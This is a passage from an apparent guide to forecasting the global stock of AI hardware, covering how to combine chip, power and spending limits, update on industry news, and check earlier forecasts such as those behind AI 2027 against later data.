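Suppose the industry has just enough electricity for the chips it makes. A fab problem then halves the supply of new chips, and a grid problem halves the supply of new power. The supply of usable new hardware falls by half, because half the power can run half the chips. Adding the two losses would incorrectly leave no new hardware, and multiplying the remaining halves would incorrectly leave a quarter.

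### Five ways to represent influence

| Form | What the forecaster supplies | Adequate for |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage adjustments | One percentage per factor | Small, unrelated effects |
| Elasticities | The percentage change in supply when a factor rises 1% | Moderate changes while the same input stays scarce |
| Scenario tree | A probability and a forecast for each branch | One or two events that change everything, such as a blockade |
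| Bayesian network | The probability of each event, given the events that influence it | Many events with shared causes |
| Simulation with limits | A range for each limit in each year, and how far their errors go together | Forecasts several years ahead, when the scarce input may change |

Percentages are good enough for the Texas grid pause or Meta's revised budget, which each moved the forecast by less than 1%. Multiplying also works when the quantity being forecast is the product of the factors. AI 2027's compute forecast multiplies 1.35x annual growth in chip efficiency by 1.65x annual growth in chip production to get about 2.25x annual growth in the stock of compute.

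Elasticities can be used to estimate the effects of larger changes. EA Crux Project's *Compute Forecast Model Sketch*, an outline with placeholder numbers, gives fab capacity an elasticity of 0.8 with respect to ASML's machine output. A 50% increase in machine output would then raise fab capacity by 38%, since 1.5^0.8 is 1.38. But an elasticity estimated while machines are scarce no longer applies once cleanrooms or power run short.

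The sketch's sample code also contains two mistakes that are easy to make. It calculates fab capacity from the machines ASML builds in a single year, leaving out those chipmakers already own. It also calculates spending on AI compute but never uses the result, so a collapse in spending would leave the modeled chip output unchanged.

The same sketch has a scenario tree with four branches for 2030. The optimistic branch has a probability of 20% but contributes more than half of the average outcome, so the average depends mostly on how extreme that branch is. A tree also assigns no probability to outcomes between its branches unless each branch covers a range.

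A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which arrows show which events influence others. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, which covers the same work as Molly's essay, suggests building one by asking "why do I think this?" at each event and adding the answer as another level. Two people can then put their own probabilities on each other's diagrams to see where they disagree.

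Networks are most useful when factors share a cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI demand has a 0.5 chance of being strong. Chipmakers and power companies each expand on time with probability 0.9 if demand is strong and 0.3 if it's weak, which gives each a 0.6 chance overall. Treating them as independent puts the chance that both expand on time at 0.36, but it is actually 0.45. Learning that the chipmakers have expanded on time also raises the chance that the power companies will from 0.6 to 0.75, even though neither affects the other.

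### The smallest of three limits

New AI hardware needs chips, power and money, so the amount the industry can add is the smallest of the three limits. Suppose each limit for 2028 has a median of 60 GW, a little less than the 67 GW the slowing baseline implies. Each is lognormal with a log standard deviation of 0.4, which puts 90% of outcomes between 31 and 116 GW.

The obvious forecast is 60 GW, but it's much too high. The smallest limit exceeds 60 GW only if all three do. If they are independent, the chance of that is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. For any other amount x, the same reasoning gives

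P(smallest limit > x) = P(one limit > x)³

The median is the x that makes the left side 0.5, so each limit must exceed it with a probability of 0.794, the cube root of 0.5. In a normal distribution, that point lies 0.82 standard deviations below the median:

60 × e^(−0.82 × 0.4) ≈ 43 GW

The forecast is lower because at least one of the three uncertain limits will usually fall below its median, even though none of the three estimates is pessimistic.

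The result depends on whether the errors go together:

| Correlation between the limits | Chance that all three exceed 60 GW | Median of the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 43 GW |
| 0.5 | 25% | 47 GW |
| 0.8 | 35% | 52 GW |
| 1 | 50% | 60 GW |

Two limits are correlated here if a forecaster who learned that one had beaten expectations would have reason to raise the estimate for the other. Chips and power can both grow every year without being correlated in this sense. The IEA points out that data centres now depend on capital markets, which makes their growth sensitive to investors' mood. A change in mood would affect orders for both chips and power equipment, so in practice the two would be correlated. With a correlation of 1, the forecasts for all three limits always miss by the same factor, so the limits act as a single limit.

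Past sales already reflect whatever was scarce at the time, so extending the sales trend gives an estimate of the smallest of the three limits. A forecaster who sets the median of all three limits to that trend would subtract the effect of scarcity twice. For the smallest of three independent limits to have a median of 60 GW, each needs a median of about 83 GW.

Splitting a limit into parts also lowers the forecast. If a forecaster replaces "power" with three independent limits (generation, grid connections and transformers), each with a median of 60 GW, the model has five limits and its median falls from 43 to 38 GW. Those three have much in common, so the model should either give their errors a high correlation or keep them as one limit.

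### Why effects don't add

If the chip limit is known to be 60 GW and the power limit 80 GW, doubling the power adds nothing. When the limits are uncertain, doubling one of them helps a little, because it might have been the binding one. These are the results for the three independent limits:

| Limits doubled | Median addition | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 GW | |
| One | 48 GW | 5 GW |
| Two | 58 GW | 15 GW |
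| All three | 86 GW | 43 GW |

Adding up three separate gains of 5 GW would give 15 GW, about a third of the true effect.

For a small change, the elasticity of supply with respect to a limit is roughly the probability that the limit binds. Each of the three limits binds in a third of cases, so raising one by 10% raises the median by about 3%. The elasticity shrinks as the limit rises, so doubling the limit raises the median by only 11%.

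This offers a quick test of other people's models. If the limits are known, at most one of them can raise the year's total when relaxed alone. *Supply Capacity Model* (2026), a set of findings written by an automated pipeline, takes the smallest of its chip, power, data-centre and spending limits. In its sensitivity table, doubling data-centre power has no effect on compute in 2040, as expected if that limit is slack. But doubling chip shipments alone multiplies the total by 1.5, and doubling spending alone multiplies it by 1.4. These two results can't both be right unless the code links chips and spending in a way the model's description omits.

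### Substitution between inputs

A strict minimum assumes that nothing can stand in for the scarce input. Spare power can in fact make up for a few missing chips, since owners can keep old hardware running and designers can use older, less efficient manufacturing processes. A softer formula allows for this:

supply = ((chips^−k + power^−k) ÷ 2)^(−1/k)

With enough chips for 60 GW and enough power for 120 GW, a very large k gives the strict answer of 60 GW, a k of 4 gives 70 GW, and a k of 1 gives 80 GW. Nobody has measured k for AI hardware, so forecasters have to choose it by judgement. It should be high for the next few quarters and lower for a forecast several years out, because companies will have had time to redesign chips and move projects.

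If a model's packaging limit covers only TSMC's CoWoS, the limit will be too tight, because chip designers also use other suppliers. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia sent H200s meant for China to Amkor for packaging, and that Amazon and Google have begun using Intel's packaging technology for some of their chips.

Buyers can also pay for more power. In 2024, Epoch AI put the cost of a gas plant without carbon capture at about $900 per kilowatt. An H100 costs about $30,000 and needs 1.7 kW, counting its share of the data centre's power use, so a plant to run it would add roughly $1,500, or 5%, which buyers can easily afford. But turbines, permits and grid connections take time, so extra spending can't raise the power limit much within a year or two.

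### How shortages change later supply

High prices encourage suppliers to expand, but they expand slowly. The AI boom began in late 2022, yet TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, according to Chiam and colleagues. A fab started that year would reach full output between 2028 and 2030. Data centres can be built faster. Epoch AI puts typical lead times for a cluster of about 100,000 chips at one to two years, although xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days.

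These delays can cause gluts as well as shortages. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) compares four demand paths with companies' announced capacity. On the worst path, demand peaks in 2027 and the market crashes in 2028, just as new memory fabs open. The comparison holds capacity fixed on every path, although companies would cancel some projects in a slump and add more in a boom. It is therefore better evidence of whether a path leads toward shortage or glut than of how large the hardware stock will be.

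Growth in power supply can also be self-limiting. *AI for AI* (2026) ran 1,000 simulations of electricity supply and data-centre demand from 2025 to 2031. In these simulations, rapid expansion of generation can lower prices enough to discourage further building, even while demand is rising. A model in which shortages speed up construction but falling prices never slow it will therefore be too optimistic about supply in later years.

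The response to today's chip shortage matters much more for a 2031 forecast than for a 2029 one.

### Epoch AI's 2024 study

The best-known model of this kind is *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which Epoch AI published in August 2024. It concerns the largest training run. A training run is the computation that produces one AI model, and its size is measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP (2 followed by 25 zeros), and the largest runs had been growing about 4x a year.

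Epoch AI estimated four limits separately:

| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run it would allow (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 GW across a network of US sites | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e for one run | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text or their equivalent) | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | Unavoidable delays as chips exchange results | 3e30 to 1e32 |

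Epoch AI took the tightest limit and concluded that training runs of 2e29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Growth of 4x a year would also lead to runs of that size by then. Power was most likely to be the first constraint, followed by chips.

A developer can train on one large campus or across a network of smaller sites, so the study's model took the larger of those two options before comparing power with the other limits. It also used a correlation of 0.5, set by judgement, between growth in US data-centre power and growth in chip production, on the reasoning that large investments in one would come with large investments in the other. The model applied this correlation with a Gaussian copula, which makes the random draws for the two inputs tend to rise and fall together without changing the range for each.

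A result about one training run is weak evidence about the world's stock of chips, because a run can grow by using a larger share of that stock. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 follow-up, a leading run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity. Runs were growing 4–5x a year and installed capacity 2.3x. At those rates, a run would take three to four years to reach 26% of capacity, the share that one developer could devote to it according to the 2024 study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same room for growth to argue that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from scaling before 2030 if investment continues.

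*Supply Capacity Model* mistakenly uses the study's median of 100 million H100e as a guide to the whole world's stock in 2030. That figure was one developer's allocation, and if that developer held 26% of the world's stock, the total would be about 385 million.

It also uses the study's 24-fold gain in power efficiency. Only a factor of 4 came from better hardware. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic added a factor of 2, and longer runs added a factor of 3, but neither reduces the power a chip draws. With the hardware gain alone, the model's 80 GW for 2030 would run about 190 million H100e. After both corrections, power is a tighter limit than chips, although in the published findings power is never the limit.

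### Updating the study's inputs

Two years of data show that the study was far too low on power and about right on chips.

| Input | 2024 study | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US power for AI, end of 2025 | 6.5 GW | Roughly 20 GW |
| Power for one developer | About 8 GW for one run in 2030 | OpenAI had 1.9 GW in 2025 and forecasts over 10 GW in 2027 |
| Annual growth in compute sold | 1.9x to 2.9x | About 2.5x |
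| CoWoS wafers a month, end of 2026 | About 87,000 | 90,000–110,000 expected |
| AI's share of advanced wafers | About 20% | Just under 60% of 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 |

The 6.5 GW follows from the study's 3 GW at the end of 2023 and its growth rate of 47% a year. The later figure starts from the 30 GW of AI capacity worldwide in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States. That share of the 30 GW would be 22 GW, or a little less because chips in China use more power for the same computing.

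Epoch AI interprets OpenAI's internal forecast as perhaps 12 GW by the end of 2027 for all the company's work. Half of that would match the study's estimate of the 6 GW needed for a 2e29 FLOP training run in 2030, although 2027 chips would do less computing with the same power.

If US power for AI stayed three times as high as the study expected, a training run could use about 25 GW by 2030, enough for 8e29 FLOP. The study's median estimate for chip supply allowed 9e29 FLOP. But that much power would require more than 90 GW for AI in the United States, while the IEA's projection implies at most 90–120 GW for the whole world. So US power for AI probably won't stay that far above the study's forecast, and the power and chip limits are now too close to rank confidently.

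The study's view of wafers is now its most outdated part. Epoch AI thought AI chips could plausibly come to dominate TSMC's most advanced production but left that possibility out of its main analysis. Growth in chip output has matched the forecast so far because AI companies took wafers from other customers, but that source of growth is running out.

### Chips or power?

Epoch AI's emphasis shifted during 2025. Earlier in the year, it expected AI companies to get the chips and capital they needed but thought they might run into power constraints by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. By December, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI were arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than most people believed.

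Chiam and colleagues argue that silicon had become the main constraint by March 2026. They think packaging and data-centre power held the industry back in earlier years, but that by then the largest buyers would have installed more hardware if they could have got it. They also found that small clusters were almost impossible to rent and that rental prices were rising even for chips almost two generations old. The rental market is weak evidence, since a power shortage would also limit the number of chips in operation. Full production lines at TSMC and sold-out memory are better evidence, because if power were much the tighter limit, unused chips would pile up and buyers would eventually order fewer.

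*Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video's footprint, also identifies packaging and memory as the first supply limits, but it relies on Epoch AI's figures for 2025, so it adds no independent support.

On the other side, Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* calls access to electricity the main bottleneck, because of the wait for grid connections rather than a lack of generation. Goldman Sachs has warned that the US grid could severely limit the industry's growth, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft's data centre delays in 2026 fit this view, though data centres can also be late for reasons other than power.

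A course page from Stanford reaches the same conclusion with a weaker argument. It lists chip production growing 45% a year and energy capacity growing 15%, and treats the slowest-growing factor as the bottleneck. Growth rates alone can't identify the bottleneck. If there were twice as much power as the chips needed, it would take three years at those rates for the chips to need all of it. The comparison also ignores efficiency improvements and the chance that AI will take a larger share of the energy.

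Much of the disagreement is about when and where each limit applies. Chip supply looks like the tighter limit for the world in 2026 and 2027, while power already binds in some regions and could bind more widely by the end of the decade. A forecaster can include both limits in one model. Suppose the chip limit for 2028 has a median of 60 GW and a log standard deviation of 0.3. The power limit has a higher median of 75 GW but is less certain, with a log standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are independent, chips bind in about 65% of simulated cases and power in the other 35%.

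| Change | Median addition |
|---|---|
| None | 53 GW |
| 50% more power | 58 GW |
| 50% more chips | 67 GW |
| 50% more of both | 79 GW |

Someone who found the power argument more convincing could lower that median to 60 GW. The two limits would then be equally likely to bind, and the median addition would fall from 53 to 49 GW. That is a small change in the total, but the dispute matters much more to someone deciding whether to build a fab or a power station.

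### A short simulation

This pseudocode tracks the stock, starting from about 52 million H100e at the end of 2026, which is the figure in both baselines if chips last five years. The correlation between the limits is r.

```
repeat 10,000 times
    shared = random normal(0, 1)
    for each limit in chips, power, money
        own = random normal(0, 1)
        error[limit] = exp(0.4 × (√r × shared + √(1 − r) × own))
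        boost[limit, all years] = 1
    stock = 52
    for year = 2027 to 2029
        for each limit
            available[limit] = central[limit, year] × error[limit]
                               × boost[limit, year]
        tightest = limit with the smallest available value
        stock = stock + available[tightest] − retired[year]
        multiply boost[tightest] by 1.1 from year + lead[tightest] onwards
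        record tightest
    record stock
report the median and 90% range of the stock
report how often each limit was tightest
```

The boost represents new investment. Each time a limit binds, suppliers expand it by 10% after a lead time of, say, three years for chips, two for power and one for money. At the start of each run, the model also draws at random whether Taiwan is blockaded, which happens in 5% of runs and cuts the chip limit.

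The central values below are invented, in millions of H100e that each limit would allow the industry to add.

| Limit | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 75 | 140 | 220 |
| Power | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Money | 80 | 150 | 260 |

Without random errors, chips are the binding limit in 2027 and 2028, and power is in 2029. The industry adds 415 million H100e, about 7 million retire, and the stock reaches 460 million. The boosts don't affect this total because they all arrive after 2029. The next table omits the errors and boosts and changes each limit by 20% in every year.

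| Limit changed | Stock after a 20% cut (million H100e) | Stock after a 20% rise (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 393 | 475 |
| Power | 400 | 480 |
| Money | 429 | 460 |
| All three | 377 | 543 |

Cutting one factor lowers supply by more than raising it increases supply, because a cut can turn a factor that wasn't limiting supply into one that is. Raising the three factors separately adds a total of 35 million, but raising them together adds 83 million. Cutting them separately removes a total of 158 million, nearly twice as much as cutting them together.

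Including the errors again lowers the forecast and widens its range. With a correlation of 0.5, a rough calculation puts the median stock at about 400 million, 13% lower than in the run without errors. A spreadsheet model built only from central estimates won't show this drop.

The simulation is too strict in one respect, because it discards whatever is left unused each year. The unused power from 2027 and 2028, enough for 35 million H100e, would still be available in 2029. Carrying it forward makes chips the binding limit in all three years and raises the stock without errors to 480 million.

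The minimum should also include the power limit, but only if the question is about how much hardware is running or if waits for power are long enough to reduce orders.

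## Updating when news arrives

News about AI hardware comes out every day, and most of it should change a forecast for 2029 by less than 1%. A forecaster can estimate the size of each change by asking five questions:

1. Which factor does the news bear on?
2. How much of it did the forecast already assume?
3. How likely is it to be true, or to happen as announced?
4. When could it change the amount of hardware?
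5. Will that factor be the binding limit by then?

Suppose a memory maker announces a plant that would raise the world's HBM output by 10% in 2029. The forecaster gives the plant a 75% chance of opening on time and had already assumed 3% more output from plants that nobody had announced yet. Memory has a 50% chance of being the binding limit that year. (All these numbers are invented.)

change in 2029 sales = (10% × 0.75 − 3%) × 0.5 ≈ 2.3%

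On the slowing baseline, that is about 5 million H100e, or 1% of the stock at the end of 2029. Sales before 2029 don't change. If the forecaster had already assumed 8% more output, the same announcement would lower the forecast slightly, because a 75% chance of 10% more output is an expected increase of only 7.5%.

### Evidence about an event

News often concerns a factor that the forecaster has written as a yes-or-no event. The forecaster then revises that event's probability and uses it to recalculate the forecast. In the earlier example, E was a spending cut by the five largest buyers, with a probability of 0.3. The stock had a 0.2 chance of passing 500 million H100e if E happened and a 0.6 chance if it didn't.

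Suppose one of the five asks its suppliers to postpone deliveries. The forecaster thinks this would happen in 40% of cases where a cut follows and 10% of cases where none does, so the likelihood ratio is 4.

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × 4 ≈ 1.71

Odds of 1.71 to 1 are a probability of 1.71 ÷ 2.71, or about 0.63. The chance of passing the threshold falls from 0.48 to about 0.35:

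0.63 × 0.2 + 0.37 × 0.6 ≈ 0.35

Keeping the 0.2 and the 0.6 fixed assumes that the news affects the forecast only by changing the chance of E, which may be false. If the buyer postponed because a new chip was late, fewer chips would be available whether or not budgets fell. The forecaster might then lower the two conditional chances to 0.15 and 0.5, and the overall chance would be 0.28.

A rumour of a postponement has a smaller likelihood ratio than a confirmed one. Suppose newspapers would report a real postponement 90% of the time and would run a false story 10% of the time when there was none. The chance of seeing the story is then 0.42 if a cut is coming and 0.18 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio drops to 2.3. The probability of E rises only to 0.50, and the chance of passing is 0.40.

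The forecaster also has to update when no postponement happens, which is easy to forget because nothing is reported. With the same figures, the absence of a postponement has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.9, which lowers E from 0.30 to 0.22. Before the period begins, there is a 19% chance that E will rise to 0.63 and an 81% chance that it will fall to 0.22, for an average of 0.30. A good forecaster will therefore usually record E drifting down for several quarters, and this doesn't show that the earlier estimates were too high.

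### Evidence about a growth rate

Growth compounds, so it is natural to measure errors in a growth rate on a log scale, where doubling and halving are steps of the same size. Suppose a forecaster has a prior of 3.3x a year with a log standard deviation of 0.15, and new evidence points to 2.5x with a log standard deviation of 0.10. The 0.15 is slightly more cautious than the 0.13 implied by the interval in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and the 0.10 is invented.

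Each estimate gets a weight of one divided by its squared standard deviation, which is 44 for the prior and 100 for the evidence:

(44 × ln 3.3 + 100 × ln 2.5) ÷ 144 ≈ 1.00

Converting back from logs gives about 2.7x. The combined standard deviation is 0.083, smaller than either original, because the formula treats the two figures as independent measurements of the same thing.

The 2.5x and 3.3x growth estimates aren't independent. The 2.5x comes from roughly ten quarters of sales starting in 2024, and about eight of those were already in the table used to estimate the 3.3x. Giving the 2.5x its full weight would count most of those sales twice. Both estimates also depend on Epoch AI's estimates of chip prices. If those prices are off by the same percentage every quarter, the growth rate isn't affected, but an error that grows over time would distort both estimates in the same direction.

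One way to avoid the double counting is to use only the new sales as evidence. Two quarters are weak evidence of an annual growth rate, so an estimate based on them might have a standard deviation of 0.25. If that estimate were also 2.5x, the updated forecast would be growth of 3.1x a year. Starting from 13 million H100e sold in 2025, growth of 3.1x leads to about 1.15 billion sold in 2029, while 2.7x leads to about 715 million, so the double counting has a large effect on the forecast.

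Neither is the best forecast, though, because the formula assumes a constant rate and the 3.3x includes the 2023 surge. A forecaster who thinks that surge was a one-off should drop the older figure, which the baseline averages in.

### Three pieces of news from 2026

The sizes below are rough, and the Rubin delay is hypothetical.

| News | Direction | Rough size | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's TPU shipments double | Up | 1% of cumulative sales | End of 2027 |
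| Broadcom's plan for 20 GW of chips | Up | At most 1.5% of cumulative sales | End of 2028 |
| Nvidia's Rubin slips by a quarter | Down | 4% of cumulative sales, then 1% of the stock | End of 2027, then end of 2029 |

On 4 November, Somala and You estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom had shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. The newer chips are faster, so the computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100e.

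Much of this was public two months earlier. Epoch AI bases its TPU figures largely on Broadcom's results, which came out on 2 September. Broadcom's AI chip revenue for May to July was 54% higher than in the previous quarter, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代*. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reported that Broadcom also forecast $21.7 billion for the following quarter, a further rise of 30%. A forecaster who expected computing power to grow by the same 54% would have predicted 1.54 million H100e, and the surprise would have been 0.46 million. This assumes that Epoch AI's third quarter is the same as Broadcom's, which isn't certain.

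In February, a UBS analyst forecast that Broadcom would ship about 3.7 million TPUs in 2026, according to Mint's *Nvidia and Broadcom’s AI chips will go head-to-head. How they compare*. That averages 925,000 a quarter, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 485,000 for the second quarter and 800,000 for the third. Someone who expected the UBS total should have been disappointed, because Broadcom would need to have shipped about 2.4 million in the first and fourth quarters combined to reach it.

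The surprise is also within the error of the estimate, since it is 30% of the expected figure and Epoch AI had raised its TPU estimates by 36% in one revision in January. If the surprise is real and lasts through 2027, an extra 0.46 million H100e per quarter for six quarters adds 2.8 million. But TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were full, so some of the extra TPUs were made with wafers that would have gone to other chips. Halving the gain to account for this, which is a guess, leaves 1.4 million H100e, or 1% of the baseline's 134 million. The forecast of Google's share should rise by more than that.

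The 20 GW plan by Broadcom and its financial partners has a larger headline figure but changes the forecast even less. The computing is for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, and only about the first gigawatt has financing. Counting 10% of the other 19 GW, in line with the discount for announcements, gives 1.9 GW. That would power about 4 million H100e at the efficiency expected in 2028, or 1.5% of cumulative sales under the slowing baseline.

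Even 1.5% is probably too much, because the baseline already needs customers on this scale. In it, the industry sells over 200 million H100e in 2027 and 2028, while the full 20 GW would power only about 38 million. Broadcom's TPUs already made up roughly a quarter of sales in the third quarter. More money in 2027 also can't raise wafer output beyond TSMC's capacity. The plan may matter more for 2031, if it helps persuade TSMC to approve another fab. A second completed financing deal would be a good reason to raise the 10%.

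The third item is that Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. This was a delay only for someone who had expected sales by then, and Epoch AI says Nvidia had started shipping the chips only recently. A trend fitted to past sales also includes earlier lulls between chip generations, so the right update in August was close to zero. A lack of Rubin sales in the quarter to October would have been better evidence of a problem.

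To estimate the effect of a real delay, the forecaster needs to know how much faster Rubin is than the chips it replaces. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's research, puts one Rubin at about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, Nvidia's previous system, for running AI agents. That ratio doesn't convert directly into H100e, because a GB300 is worth eight H200s for running AI agents but about 2.5 in 8-bit arithmetic.

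Suppose Rubin is twice as fast as the B300 in 8-bit arithmetic, and that Nvidia would have made 10 million H100e of Rubins in one quarter of 2027. If it uses the same memory and packaging for B300s instead, the industry gets 5 million H100e, and cumulative sales at the end of 2027 are 4% lower. Later production doesn't make up the missing 5 million, but by the end of 2029 the shortfall is only about 1% of the stock in the slowing baseline.

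The reason for the delay matters as much as its length. If finished chips wait three months for a cooling part, the industry sells them a quarter late, with no effect on 2029.

### How good forecasters update

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) is the largest study of how people revise real forecasts. It used data from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The main sample was 515 people who had each revised forecasts on at least ten questions. The 481 questions were mostly about geopolitics and stayed open for a median of 81 days.

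They measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is 2 × (1 − the probability given to the correct answer)². A perfect forecast scores 0 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5. To avoid using the same data twice, they measured each person's updating habits on a random half of the questions and accuracy on the other half. They then divided people at the median update frequency (1.6 forecasts per question) and the median revision size (19 percentage points).

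| Average Brier score (lower is better) | Infrequent revisions | Frequent revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Large revisions | 0.432 | 0.374 |
| Small revisions | 0.394 | 0.292 |

When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with revisions up to 30% smaller, scores got up to 4% worse. Making the revisions 20–30% larger improved scores by 0.3%. Forecasters who made small revisions did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction. Those who revised often started out no better than anyone else and became more accurate as they went along.

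Re-entering the same forecast was associated with slightly worse accuracy. This suggests that revisiting a question does little good if the forecaster only confirms the old number, although forecasters who do this may differ in other ways.

The best causal evidence comes from the tournament's training experiment, which randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of instruction on base rates, combining sources and updating. Training improved accuracy by 8–10% and made revisions 12% smaller on average. Atanasov and colleagues attribute 29% of the improvement to the smaller revisions, though the interval is wide (9–55%). The instructors hadn't told anyone to make small changes. Learning to start from a base rate probably improved the first forecast, so later news was less surprising.

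How much of this applies to a forecast for 2029 is uncertain. The tournament's questions usually resolved within months, and participants answered an average of 113 each, learning their scores along the way. Nobody can get that much practice with four-year compute forecasts. Much of the benefit of frequent revision also came as questions neared resolution, when forecasters can often see which answer is becoming likely, whereas most news in 2026 reveals far less about 2029.

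Compute news may also come in larger steps. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where big shifts are common, such as in drug trials, which release a few very informative results. Quarterly shipments provide evidence gradually, but a blockade of Taiwan would be a sudden, large shift. If Taiwan's exports stopped permanently at the start of 2028, a forecaster would need to cut the 2029 forecast by about two-thirds at once, and one who updated in small steps would be wrong for months.

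The tournament's forecasters succeeded with small changes, but they were revising their own judgements, not a model's output. The study cites earlier work by Fildes and others, in which experts made statistical forecasts worse with small adjustments and better with large ones. People often make small adjustments just to show that they are paying attention. The tournament result therefore doesn't justify adjusting a simulation's output slightly after each headline. It is safer to change an input, such as the probability of a spending cut, and run the model again.

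The finding most likely to carry over to compute is the value of a good starting forecast followed by regular revision. Participants averaged one revision per question over 81 days, or roughly one a quarter. Quarterly revision is sensible for compute because companies also report quarterly, though the study doesn't show that it is the best frequency. The tournament's most accurate forecasters averaged about five forecasts per question, and among them, revising even more often was not significantly linked to accuracy.

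### Keeping a log

A log helps a forecaster notice when two headlines are based on the same evidence. For example, Epoch AI published three findings about computing capacity in three weeks, and all of them used its estimates of chip sales.

| Date in 2026 | News | Evidence behind it | Change to the forecast | Check again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October | Quarterly additions growing 2.5x a year | Chip sales database | None, since the baseline already uses 2.5x | February review |
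| 4 November | TPU computing power doubles | Largely Broadcom's September results | +1% for the end of 2027 | Broadcom's next results |
| 18 November | Total capacity up 2.6x in a year | Chip sales database | None, same sales | February review |

Each entry should also record the forecast before and after the change and explain the size of the change. Epoch AI's public changelog is a good model because it lists corrections that nearly cancel out, which nobody could detect from the final count.

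Counting one story several times can distort a forecast more than misjudging it once. In the spending example, the postponement raised E from 0.3 to 0.63. A forecaster who reads about it in three places and applies the ratio of 4 each time multiplies the odds by 64, which raises E to 0.96. The chance of passing the threshold then falls to 0.21 instead of 0.35.

A second newspaper with its own source does add evidence. If both papers are as reliable as in the rumour example and make their mistakes independently, E rises from 0.50 after one story to 0.61 after two. Further confirmations cannot raise E past 0.63, because they can only establish that the buyer postponed its deliveries, and even a postponement known for certain has a ratio of 4.

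Copies of an estimate can be hard to recognise. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* gives a total of 17.1 million H100e and credits growth of 3.3x a year to Stanford University's AI Index. The total is probably from an older version of the data behind Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million, because the growth rate and the description of Nvidia's share match Epoch AI's January page. *Yapay zekânın gücü 7 ayda ikiye katlanıyor*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, gives a doubling time of seven months for capacity, which is equivalent to the same 3.3x a year, and cites no source for it.

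Suppose someone starts from 2.5x with a log standard deviation of 0.15 and gives each report of 3.3x the same uncertainty. Counting the 3.3x estimate once produces 2.9x. Counting it three times produces 3.1x, which raises the forecast for 2029 sales by about a third.

A number can also lose its date when someone copies it. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues put the number of AI chips "today" at about 20 million, citing Epoch AI. They were writing in the months before the November 2026 elections, but 20 million was Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025, and the baseline passes 30 million by the middle of 2026. A forecaster who logged the 20 million as a new reading would think that growth had stopped.

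Announcements are especially easy to count more than once because companies describe the same plan in different ways. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* splits Broadcom's plans by customer, with 5 GW for Anthropic in 2027, another 10 GW in 2028 and more than 5 GW for OpenAI in Broadcom's 2028 financial year. Those add up to the same 20 GW. The 5 GW for 2027 is probably the April deal in MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, and Rallies' *Broadcom to Supply 3.5GW Google TPU Compute for Anthropic Starting 2027* seems to give a smaller number for the same deal. Adding up all four reports gives 48.5 GW, more than twice what Broadcom has planned.

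Four reviews a year are enough for most of the log. Late February, May, August and November are convenient because TSMC, the largest buyers and Nvidia have all reported by then. A few events, such as a halt to Taiwan's exports or a large buyer cancelling orders, call for an immediate review. The forecaster can list these in advance, using a rule like "anything that might move the forecast by 10%".

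The "check again" column is for cases where expected news doesn't arrive. If Broadcom's partners have financed nothing beyond the first gigawatt by mid-2027, very little of the 20 GW can be running by the end of 2028, and the forecaster should remove whatever the announcement added to the forecast.

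## Checking the forecast against outcomes

Nobody can grade a forecast for 2029 yet, but some forecasts from 2025 have already met more than a year of data. The most detailed is the one that Romeo Dean wrote in April 2025 for the scenario AI 2027. Dean multiplied two growth rates, one for the computing done per square millimetre of chip and one for the total area of chips produced:

1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.2x a year

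Dean estimated the stock at 10 million H100e in March 2025 and expected about 100 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's sales table adds up to 9.6 million for March 2025, so Dean's starting estimate was close.

| Quantity | Dean's figure | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in 2023 | 2 million H100e | 1.3 million (Nvidia and Google only) |
| Sales in 2024 | 5 million | 5.3 million |
| Sales in 2025 | 11 million | about 13 million |
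| Stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million, before retirements |
| Stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | about 42 million by the end of September |
| Data-centre cost per H100e, 2025 | $25,000 | about $27,400 |
| AI data-centre power, end of 2025 | 15 GW | about 30 GW |

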